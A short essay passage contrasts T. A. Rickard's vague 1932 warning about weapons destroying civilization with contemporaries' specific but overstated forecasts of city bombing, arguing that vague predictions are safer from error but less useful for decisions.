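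Palladium gives an example from between the world wars. In 1932, T. A. Rickard warned in *Man and Metals* that modern weapons might destroy civilization, but he didn't say which weapons. Some of his contemporaries predicted that air forces would bomb cities indiscriminately. They were right about the bombing, though they greatly overestimated its effect on the course of a war. Rickard's warning contains no such mistake, but it would have been much less useful to anyone deciding whether to build air-raid shelters.
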